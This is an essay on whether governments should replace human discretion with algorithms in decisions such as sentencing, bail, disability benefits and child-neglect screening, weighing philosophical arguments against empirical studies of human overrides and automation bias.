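The philosopher Christine Susienka gives the most direct defence of human decisions in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She argues that people facing a life sentence or an insurer's refusal to pay for life-saving treatment are owed "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to someone simply as a person, rather than for something they have done well. In her view, somebody in such cases must appreciate what the decision will mean for this particular life, endorse the decision and communicate it.

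Much of the literature on AI and responsibility is about whom to blame when a machine makes a mistake, but Susienka's objection applies even when the machine is right. She argues that a judge has duties towards the defendant, and a doctor towards the patient, that neither can fulfil by passing on a program's conclusion. The program can't fulfil them either, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and doesn't share human vulnerability.

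She thinks the people who hand over such decisions may also lose the capacities they no longer use, and with them their sense of responsibility for how their society treats people. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on ordinary people taking part in forming the values they live by.

Susienka argues that treating people identically is not the same as recognising any of them. This seems a fair answer to the view that a court treats people as equals if it gives everyone the same AI judge. A harder problem is that a defendant can't see what a judge feels. Two judges might pronounce the same sentence in the same words, though one lost sleep over the case and the other was thinking about something else.

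If only the first judge respects the defendant, then respect depends on something no court can check or guarantee. If both judges do, then the role matters more than the feeling, and a judge who had carefully reviewed a machine's recommendation could presumably fill that role too. Susienka's wording allows this, because she asks for a person to endorse the judgement, not to reach it unaided. But she doubts that people with the power to override a machine would often use it.

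Her conclusion is also modest, since she claims a right to a human decision in "at least some" high-stakes cases and wants public debate to determine which. Her argument does not require a person to deliberate over a warning sign on a gate.

### My case, or people like me

Susienka also objects that a program never really considers the individual. "I deserve a judgment about my case", she writes, and not a report on people who resemble her in a few respects. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, calls the underlying value individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits rather than by generalising from others. Since machine learning works by generalising, he concludes that only human judgement can provide individual justice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, Anastasopoulos (2025) is similarly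 concerned that tools that govern through statistical regularities can mishandle atypical cases.

A puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen shows why deliberating over the individual case might matter even when the odds are right. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid to get in. Any one spectator is therefore 50.1 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, and civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Yet it would be unjust to make a spectator pay on that basis, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. Testimony from a witness who saw him climb the fence could justify it, even though witnesses are often wrong.

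But people generalise too. When an officer believes a witness, she is relying on her experience of how honest people talk. Susienka goes too far when she writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", since a surgeon who ignored survival rates would be negligent. The important difference is whether the decision-maker considers evidence from the case itself.

Scoring models mostly can't do that, but a language model can, and it generalises from its training much as the officer generalises from experience. Individual justice is therefore a good reason to distrust scores, but it doesn't obviously require a human.

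### A judge who could be in the dock

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, the people who judge should be people who could themselves be judged. Its main example is the jury. A juror who convicts a stranger knows that she might one day be the defendant, so she can regard the verdict as a constraint that the community imposes on itself. A machine has nothing to fear from its own verdicts, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would not let one judge, however accurate it became. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for machine judges when machines can also be defendants.

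In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that this shared exposure makes mercy possible, and that mercy could not be automated even in principle. Whether it could depends on what mercy is. A program can reduce a sentence. If mercy means giving up a punishment that one is entitled to inflict, a program has no entitlement of its own to give up, but neither does a judge, whose entitlement belongs to the state.

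Outside the jury room, few officials ever change places with the people they decide about. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, point out that judges and administrators often stay in their posts for years and deal with people much less fortunate than themselves. The mere possibility that the roles could have been reversed is not enough to make a system democratic. They imagine a society that picks its lifelong rulers at random in childhood, which nobody would call democratic even though anyone could have been chosen.

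Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, grants that human judges should satisfy the ideal of role-reversibility but denies that AI judges must. In his view, the ideal serves other purposes, which an AI court might achieve in other ways. For example, if the purpose is to discourage rulers from inventing cruel punishments for other people, it may be enough that the legislators who set the punishments are subject to them.

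Sparks and Jayaram suspect that the important reversal is a different one, in which we judge the officials who judge us. People can resent an official or reproach her, and she is likely to feel it, which gives them some influence over how she applies the law. It makes sense to criticise a program but not to blame it, and its designer is far enough away to claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. Their point is close to Posner's wish for someone to argue with.

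The two philosophers aren't sure how much this matters, and allow that being able to complain might be enough. Another problem is that angry people often blame whoever is nearest, and a clerk who had no choice about a refusal doesn't deserve to be shouted at. So this good depends on the official having some discretion, as well as being human.

### Officials who can refuse

Beyond their dealings with individuals, officials as a body limit what a government can do. Schmitz and Bryson argue that the variety Zacka describes enables people to question instructions and blow the whistle, and that heavy use of AI could weaken a bureaucracy's resistance to extreme policies. A government with a fully automated system might only have to change a setting to strip a minority of its benefits. Before computers, it needed thousands of people to process the files, and any of them might delay, leak or resign.

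This loss appears only when the orders turn bad, so an experiment comparing the decisions of officials and algorithms would miss it. The argument is stronger than most of the others because it doesn't depend on any theory about what machines can think or feel.

The first of two serious objections is that officials who can obstruct a wicked policy can also obstruct a lawful one that voters chose, which is partly why Weber valued obedience. Vredenburgh, in *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* (2023), still thinks officials should have more freedom to pursue their own purposes than the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli would allow. But she accepts that making bureaucracies more democratic would go against the reasons for having them.

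The other objection is that officials often don't refuse, or are ignored when they do. Robodebt went on for years despite early doubts from in-house lawyers and repeated tribunal decisions against income averaging. A developer could also train an AI system to refuse unlawful orders, and unlike an official, the system would have no pension to lose. However, a government that controls the system could probably have it retrained or replaced, whereas it can't easily change the consciences of ten thousand employees.

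A public dispute in November 2026 raised the same question on a much larger scale. Axios reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humans will, and should, safely hand over some authority to superintelligent AI, according to Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Executives at rival companies objected, and Meta's Alexandr Wang rejected any "handover" of society to AI, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted this, though Axios stood by its story, according to Newsweek. In the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he distinguished AI that governs people, which he opposes even if it would be more efficient, from AI that completes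 a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear at the extremes, but deciding a disability claim is both a task to complete and an exercise of state power over a citizen.

### Freedom from the official's mood

Sparks and Jayaram dispute the assumption, made in most of these arguments, that contact with an official is a benefit. People who have stood at a counter hoping that the official was in a good mood may agree with them. They start from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over her, whether or not he uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because she can do as she likes only if he lets her.

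Discretion gives officials a mild form of a master's power. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has power over everybody in the street, even if he is decent. Pettit considers such power harmless if, among other conditions, citizens can contest the decision and have good reason to trust the officer. Sparks and Jayaram reply that those who review a search will often defer to the officer's interpretation of a vague standard, and that trust is hard to establish. A program has no will of its own, so people don't need to win its favor.

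There are two replies to the objection that a program only carries out the will of whoever commissioned it. The first is that even a selfish ruler dominates people less if he has to announce his rules in advance, because people can then plan around them. The second is that an automated system could avoid expressing anyone's private will if elected representatives adopted it, citizens could contest its decisions, and it considered only factors that everyone could accept.

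The case for removing human discretion is persuasive for fixed rules but much less so for open standards. A Dutch driver caught by a camera can't hope for mercy from the prosecutor, but he also doesn't have to win the prosecutor over or fear prejudice because of his surname. But if a language model is used to decide what counts as reasonable suspicion, the choice passes to whoever writes its instructions, who might change them overnight for the whole country without telling anyone.

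Secret instructions affect everybody, while an official's whims affect only the people in her queue. The selfish ruler was tolerable only because people knew his rules, and secret instructions lack that advantage. Sparks and Jayaram therefore give a strong reason to replace discretion with published rules where that is possible, and then perhaps to automate those rules, but not to hand the discretion itself to a system whose instructions the public can't read.

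### Relying on what one does not understand

Another defence of automation is that people constantly rely on reasoning they can't follow. A child who doesn't yet understand burns avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to. Patients take medicines without understanding how they work, and courts sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, calls these divisions of deliberative labour.

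He distinguishes knowing conformity, where a person understands why the guidance is right, from mere conformity, where she only follows it. Mere conformity is second best, but without it people could achieve only what each could work out alone. So a bank manager who approves loans on an algorithm's advice needn't have lost any agency. If the algorithm sorts the applicants well, the manager achieves a goal he couldn't have achieved without it.

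Ferreira assumes that the process reaches a worthwhile end, and Susienka would dispute that assumption for sentencing. If part of the purpose of a sentence is that someone recognises the defendant, the correct number of years doesn't achieve the whole purpose. Ferreira allows for exceptions of roughly this kind. He says conformity alone isn't enough where the participants are supposed to gain understanding, as in education, and notes that some scholars have seriously argued the same about legal judgements.

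He also admits that people who merely conform are bad at extending guidance to new situations. Some programs for diagnosing skin cancer, for instance, learned to associate cancer with rulers, because photographs of dangerous lesions more often included one. A doctor who just followed such a program wouldn't know when to stop trusting it. A large part of the purpose of discretion is to notice when the usual guidance doesn't fit. Ferreira's argument therefore helps the bank manager more than it helps an applicant whose business is unlike any the bank has seen.

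### What people say they want

If these losses are real, we might expect people to notice them. Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels of the University of Chicago's business school told 700 participants about a health insurer that was considering using an algorithm for certain decisions about customers' plans. Chicago Booth reports that the more morally relevant participants found a decision, the more inclined they were to switch to another insurer. In a further study, participants disliked algorithms in moral matters because they expected algorithms to pursue the best outcome and ignore everything else. They also disliked human decision-makers who weighed only costs and benefits when choosing which medicines to cover, but still preferred these people to algorithms.

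In *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (2022), Jauernig and colleagues studied what people value in a human decision-maker, using experiments that gave participants an incentive to choose seriously. In the first study, participants preferred people with discretion to algorithms that rigidly applied fairness principles written by humans. The second study suggested that they valued the freedom to go beyond those principles, rather than the fact that the decision-maker was human.

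Together these results suggest that people want discretion more than they want a human decision-maker. This supports McCann's emphasis on discretion, but counts somewhat against the idea that ordinary people value human decisions as Susienka does.

However, neither set of experiments can settle the moral question. Participants were reacting to algorithms that follow fixed principles or maximise something, and a language model may do neither. An official who is free to go beyond fairness principles is also free to be unfair, and people who want officials to have that freedom may be imagining exceptions in their own favour. Preferences also change, and if people became used to AI judges and stopped minding them, Susienka would presumably think the loss had got worse. Public unease still gives a legislature a reason to hesitate, since people may not accept decisions from a system they reject,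 but that reason concerns consent rather than dignity.

### The official with thirty files

If an official has thirty files to decide in seven and a half hours, she has fifteen minutes to decide each one and write the decision letter. She won't reconsider the meaning of the statute, and she can hardly dwell on what a refusal will do to the applicant's life. A language model may well read the applicant's letter more closely than she does. An algorithm is easier to portray as cold when it is compared with an official who has all afternoon.

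To be heard, to be recognised and to have their cases considered individually, people need officials who have time for them. Where officials lack that time, most of this is already lost, and automation can't remove much more. People who care about it should probably demand more staff before they demand a ban on algorithms.

Hurry does much less damage to the remaining benefits of human decisions. An applicant can still blame an official who spent four minutes on his file, and her haste may make the blame more justified. She can still refuse an instruction to reject everyone with a foreign surname, because she can see what is wrong with the instruction without studying any one file. She and her colleagues will also still have different attitudes. These benefits depend more on having many people with some discretion than on how deeply any of them thinks about a case.

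The official does not have to stay rushed, either. If a computer issues Vancouver's dog licences, the city's officers could have more time for the dogs that bite, provided that managers let them keep the hours saved. McCann fears that agencies will instead set targets that nobody could meet without the algorithm.

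## Do people use discretion well enough to justify keeping it?

The practical case for handing decisions to algorithms is that human discretion is inconsistent, sometimes biased and usually slow. Giving the official with thirty files more time might improve her decisions, but two officials with a whole afternoon can still reach opposite answers on the same file. If that case is right, keeping a person in charge has drawbacks, which fall mostly on the people whose files are being decided. Someone who loses a benefit by mistake may take little comfort from knowing that a person deliberated over it.

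### The luck of the draw

Decisions on disability benefits can depend on who makes them as much as decisions on asylum, the best-known example. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) cites a 2011 study of the fifteen busiest judges in one office of the US Social Security Administration. The share of claims they granted ranged from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. Three judges granted no more than 30 per cent, and three others granted more than 70 per cent.

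Some of this spread may come from differences in the judges' cases, but those differences would have to be very large to explain such a wide gap within one office. More likely, many claimants got a decision that another judge in the same office would have reversed, though these figures don't show which judges were wrong.

Variation can also have a more innocent explanation. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compares workers at a child abuse hotline who decide which calls to investigate. Senior workers were far more likely to order an investigation, even when the algorithm's risk score and other features of the case were the same. They may have learned to hear something in a call that newer colleagues miss, or they may have become more suspicious over the years, and the difference in rates is consistent with both explanations.

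Coglianese, an American administrative lawyer, argues that we should compare automated systems with the officials we actually have. He accepts the objections that machine learning is opaque and can absorb bias from its data. But courts have never demanded exhaustive reasons from officials either, and he thinks designers can adjust a biased algorithm more easily than managers can rid their staff of unconscious bias. An algorithm also can't take bribes or favour the industry it regulates, provided that its designers answer to the public.

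He therefore opposes a right to a human decision, because it would lock in all the flaws of human decision-making to preserve one of its virtues. He would prefer a right to human *empathy*, which would require agencies to provide someone who listens and helps while a program decides. This perhaps separates empathy from decision-making too neatly, because an official who listens kindly but can't affect the result is offering something closer to customer service than to a hearing.

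His comparative standard seems right, but it has to apply to algorithms as well as people. Robodebt looked efficient on paper, but it billed people for debts they didn't owe. A fair comparison also has to include the arrangement most offices now use, in which an algorithm recommends a decision and a person may override it. That arrangement should be judged by whether the overrides make decisions better or worse.

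### How good does an override have to be?

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. An official then overrides 100 of the 1,000. Each override either corrects a mistake or creates one, because there are only two possible answers.

| How well the official picks the 100 cases | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
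| With some skill | 30 | 70 | 140 |
| Well enough to break even | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| With more skill | 60 | 40 | 80 |

Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and an official overrides 100 of its decisions. If 30 of her overrides correct a mistake, she is three times better than chance at finding the algorithm's errors. But the other 70 reverse correct decisions, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 140. To reduce errors, she would have to be right in more than half of her overrides, even though the algorithm is wrong in only a tenth of all cases.

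Using discretion well gets harder as algorithms improve. If an algorithm made only 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases, an official who overrode it 100 times could correct at most 10 mistakes and would introduce at least 90. So an override rate that was sensible with a less accurate algorithm can be harmful with a more accurate one, even if the official is just as skilled as before.

To reach the bottom row, the official needs relevant information that the algorithm lacks. She might know that the income on file belongs to someone else with the same name, or that the applicant missed an appointment because he was in hospital. Looking at the same inputs and feeling that the score is too high usually isn't enough, because the algorithm has already weighed them, probably more consistently. A very crude algorithm may weigh them badly, and then a second look could help. She also has to judge whether her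 extra fact outweighs everything the score reflects.

The table gives all mistakes equal weight, but mistakes often differ in how bad they are. Suppose each of the 30 corrections spares someone a wrongful refusal, and each of the 70 new mistakes approves someone who didn't qualify. The overrides are then worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as bad as a wrongful approval. For a subsistence benefit, many people would put the ratio far higher.

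### Bail judges who depart from the score

The most careful test of overrides comes from American bail courts. In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that an algorithm was substantially better than judges working alone at predicting which defendants would miss court or be arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether a judge who sees a score and can override it does better than the score alone.

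The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Each judge saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

Researchers can't easily tell which of these overrides were mistakes, because when a judge detains a man, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

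Angelova and colleagues solved this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges more or less at random to people arrested at the same time and place. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show how that group behaves when nearly all of it is free. The researchers used the differences between judges to estimate what would have happened if every defendant below that score had been released. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that no judge looked worse merely for being lenient or strict.

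The judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The city released 83 per cent of defendants, or about 31,400 people, and 2.4 per cent of that is about 750. Since the comparison holds the number of releases fixed, every extra person who was released and then got into trouble took the place of someone who would have stayed out of trouble. By this rough calculation, the algorithm would probably have released about 750 jailed defendants who would have stayed out of trouble.

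The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors in the score. Their advantage seems to have come from information outside the score. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

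It would be convenient to let only the good judges override. Unfortunately, they had about as many years of experience as the others, and the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them. (They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that is hardly a basis for assigning powers.)

The study tested quick judgements made from paperwork, which is an important qualification to its findings. The judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. A defender of discretion can fairly say that nobody in this court was deliberating in McCann's sense, though Coglianese could just as fairly reply that judges in a busy court use discretion this way.

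### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Private employers have a simpler aim than courts and don't have to hear anyone out, so their overrides should be easier to assess. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. Turnover was a serious problem, with the median worker leaving after 99 days. Introducing the test made new workers stay about a quarter longer.

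Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. They had data on 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began. Workers hired by managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher stayed for 6 to 7 per cent less time. In the output data, which covered about a quarter of workers, they found no sign that managers were accepting these shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

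A manager might make more exceptions because the green applicants happened to be weak that month. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and later hired. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too imprecise to mean much.

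The data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants who were hired because every green applicant had turned the job down. The result held up when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes that explanation less likely. They also warn against applying the result to skilled work, where an interview may reveal more. These managers didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

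The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which most departures from the treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

### Hotline workers who caught the mistake

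The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child neglect, hotline staff decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an algorithm that uses county records to estimate the risk to the child.

For a while, without staff knowing, a software fault fed the tool wrong data, often recording a zero where a family had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest.

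The workers seem to have spotted real trouble. The county went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others in the same range. They were worse at catching scores that were too high, and clearly did so only at the top of the scale. The human check therefore protected children the tool had missed more reliably than families it had wrongly flagged.

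De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call and look up the original records, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced workers kept closer to the scores, so the ability to catch errors may decline as experienced staff leave.

However, the study shows less than its title suggests. It counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the *same algorithm* would have produced with correct data. The results therefore show that the workers were good at noticing bad data, which would have been very useful in Robodebt, but not that they could outperform the tool when it was working properly.

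In another study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. (A post of the same title by the research group GroupLens (2022) gives the algorithm-only rates as 68 and 50 per cent, a gap of 18 points.) In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for things the tool handled badly.

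Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the algorithm-only scenario is theoretical, since the county never intended to use the tool without people. They instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Beforehand, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and most of that gap remained when they compared children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The tool narrowed the overall gap by 3.3 percentage points. It also cut by about 48 per cent the racial gap in how often children were removed from their homes within three months, and it made different workers' decisions more alike.

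Workers with the tool treated Black and white families more equally than workers had without it, and more equally than the tool would have done alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues also describe a randomised trial elsewhere, by Grimon and Mills, in which giving child protection workers access to a score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. The results suggested that the score freed workers to concentrate on other parts of the report. This evidence is among the strongest for decision support.

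Parole officers may also improve on the algorithm's recommendations. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that parolees reoffended less when officers moved them to stricter supervision than the algorithm had recommended. But stricter supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so this doesn't prove that the officers chose the right people.

### Why did the hotline do better than the court?

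The hotline workers had a live call and a large set of records to compare with the score. The bail judges had very little time and a report that contained most of what the algorithm used, plus a few extra details. The hiring managers had interviews, which feel informative but often aren't. These differences fit the arithmetic, in which overrides help only if people know something relevant that the algorithm doesn't. This explanation is only plausible, though, because the studies also measured success in different ways, and nobody has tested it by having the judges and hotline workers switch jobs.

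Incentives also affect how judges use their discretion. The economist Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, apparently because a judge who follows a recommendation risks less blame if the decision turns out badly.

All of this evidence is also getting old. Angelova and colleagues published their final version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, but their cases end in March 2020, and the score they tested mostly added up points for things like prior convictions. The hiring data are older, and Rittenhouse and colleagues' 2026 paper uses data from 2010 to 2020.

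None of these tools could read text, and much of the information that the better bail judges had and the algorithm lacked was written in the report in plain English, such as a note that a defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. A language model could use such notes, which probably weakens the case for human overrides based on documents and leaves a stronger case for those based on things nobody has written down. But the experiments in which language models judged test cases show that a model can read a fact without giving it the right weight, so we can't assume that the older results hold for language models, or that they don't.

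### What accuracy leaves out

Researchers can only score a decision against something they can measure, which is often a proxy for what matters under the law. The Allegheny tool was trained to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the family again if it didn't. Removal depends on what officials and courts decide, and repeat reports depend on other people's willingness to make them. A family with watchful neighbours may be reported more often than an equally troubled family in an isolated house.

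Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted these outcomes better than the workers did, but also that the workers were trying to achieve something else. It would be odd to fault the workers for this, since neither outcome is the same as a child being in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that wrongful investigations and missed cases both fell after the tool came into use, for Black and white children alike, but they too use later removals to identify mistakes.

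Bail decisions are unusually easy to evaluate because the law in that city allows judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, although arrests partly reflect where police look. Sentencing is harder to evaluate because judges may pursue several aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But young people tend to reoffend more, and a judge may also think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old. If she gives the younger defendant a lighter sentence than his score suggests, researchers who measure only reoffending could count that as a mistake, even though judges may legitimately consider blame.

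Some decisions, such as whether to require a muzzle or a short leash for a dog, have no right answer to compare them with. Researchers can still measure whether officials agree with each other, but agreement doesn't show that their decisions are good, since officials who refused every application would also agree.

Coglianese suggests testing a new system on randomly selected cases that officials also decide as usual, and having panels of experts examine the cases where the two disagree. This would work well for evaluative judgements, such as whether someone is too disabled to work. It would help much less with discretion in the strict sense, because the experts might well disagree for the same reasons officials do.

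The performance case for algorithms over people is strongest where the law requires a prediction and later events show whether it was right, and weakest where the law requires someone to choose. Most public decisions involve both, so a study that measures only the prediction will tend to underrate the person making the decision.

### When a mistake costs someone their liberty

A better study would not change McCann's view. He writes that even if an algorithm wrongly rejected people from every demographic group at the same rate, the lack of discretion would be "an independent ground of criticism".

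He is right that the way a decision is made can wrong someone even if the outcome is correct, as the Loomis case suggested. But that objection doesn't have to settle the question. The 750 or so people in jail who would have stayed out of trouble also have a complaint, since they are losing months of their lives. It seems hard to justify to them that they must stay there to preserve human judgement.

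McCann's own argument partly supports them. He argues that the constitution doesn't allow crude rules to take away people's liberty arbitrarily, and the same limit should apply to judges whose overrides are no better than random. A judge who decides before the hearing and asks no questions also gives the case little of the reasoned attention that McCann expects. In such a court, the public is exposed to human error and gets little benefit from human discretion.

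The court has alternatives to switching to the algorithm. The judges could hold proper hearings, which might improve their decisions, though Angelova and colleagues' study can't show whether they would. The legislature could also narrow the judges' power to detain people against a recommendation to release them. Judges did this in about 3,800 cases in the study because they disagreed with the score. Leaving their power to release people untouched would let them still show mercy, but would probably lead to some extra missed court dates and arrests.

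McCann's objection is more persuasive for disability benefits. Deciding whether someone can work requires judgement about pain, skills and the jobs that exist, and no later event shows whether the decision was right. The judge who granted fewer than one claim in ten may well have given every claimant a full hearing. Replacing her with an algorithm would require someone to decide what counts as a correct answer, and averaging the decisions of fifteen judges who disagree this much would not obviously produce what the law requires.

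But that claimant still has to pay the rent. Unlike a wrongly jailed defendant's lost months, her lost payments can be restored if she wins an appeal, but only if she can get by until then. An agency that insists on human discretion in her case owes her some protection against the chance of drawing a harsh judge. At a minimum, it should know which judges' decisions differ greatly from their colleagues', and have a second person review those judges' refusals.

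## Does a human in the loop keep discretion alive?

A second person who reviews a refusal helps the claimant only if that person sometimes reverses it. The same is true of the human in the loop, the most popular safeguard around algorithms, who must review or approve an algorithm's output before it takes effect. The Dutch grants official of the early 1980s was a human in the loop, and he only pressed a button. Legislators like the arrangement because it seems to meet McCann's objection while leaving the work to the algorithm. A person still makes the decision, so discretion seems to stay where the statute put it.

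### What the policies ask for

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world that tell public bodies how people should oversee algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores used in criminal justice or at Allegheny County's child neglect hotline. He used "oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular output, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a score, and not the wider supervision that a legislature or an auditor might provide.

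Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Many of these also let people request human review afterwards. Another fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, including Canada's directive and the Wisconsin ruling on Eric Loomis's sentence, which allowed judges to use the COMPAS score as long as they exercised their own discretion about it. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but it broadly means having a reviewer who has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the algorithm works, and weighs everything relevant instead of relying on the output.

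Green argues that people can't reliably do any of this. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, which the *SCHUFA* ruling has since narrowed in the European Union. Courts and child protection offices mostly have a person at the end of the process already, so the restriction doesn't apply to many of the algorithms that people protest about. A right to human review afterwards is slow and helps only those who know about it and have the energy to use it.

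Reviewers also commonly have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, as the bail judges did. Studies that Green cites found that explanations meant to help people understand an algorithm can make them trust its recommendations more, even when the recommendations are wrong. In another study, showing people how a model worked made them worse at catching its mistakes. Training reviewers and explicitly telling them to verify the output don't eliminate the tendency to defer either.

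Human oversight is difficult partly because agencies usually adopt an algorithm to get better predictions than their staff can make, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can also be harder than making one.

Green's other complaint is that officials and the public may accept algorithms they would otherwise reject if they believe a person is checking them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, but relied on the judge to guard against them. It then upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may, the defendant's protection depends on how well judges handle scores. There was little evidence that they handle them well. Austria's employment service defended its algorithm in a similar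 way. It first praised the algorithm for assessing job seekers objectively and precisely, then responded to criticism by describing it as a mere "second opinion".

Green seems right about the politics, and he would make agencies justify an algorithm in public before they adopt it. But his evidence shows people failing in two opposite ways. The police officers he describes trust the algorithm too readily, while the judges override it often and usually for the worse. Both failures cause mistakes, but a judge who overrides a score for a bad reason has still exercised discretion, whereas an official who accepts every score has not. The studies of deference therefore matter most for whether discretion survives.

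### Believing the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent.

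Experience helped, but the veterans still lost almost half of their accuracy. Mammograms have right answers, so a hospital can discover the problem later. But an animal control officer who accepts a program's classification of a dog as "hostile" may never find out that she should have questioned it.

The same thing happens outside experiments. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were, according to research that Green cites.

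However, public officials don't always defer more to machines than to people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that should have made them doubt it. In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants were more inclined to accept advice that fitted a stereotype about a person's group. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

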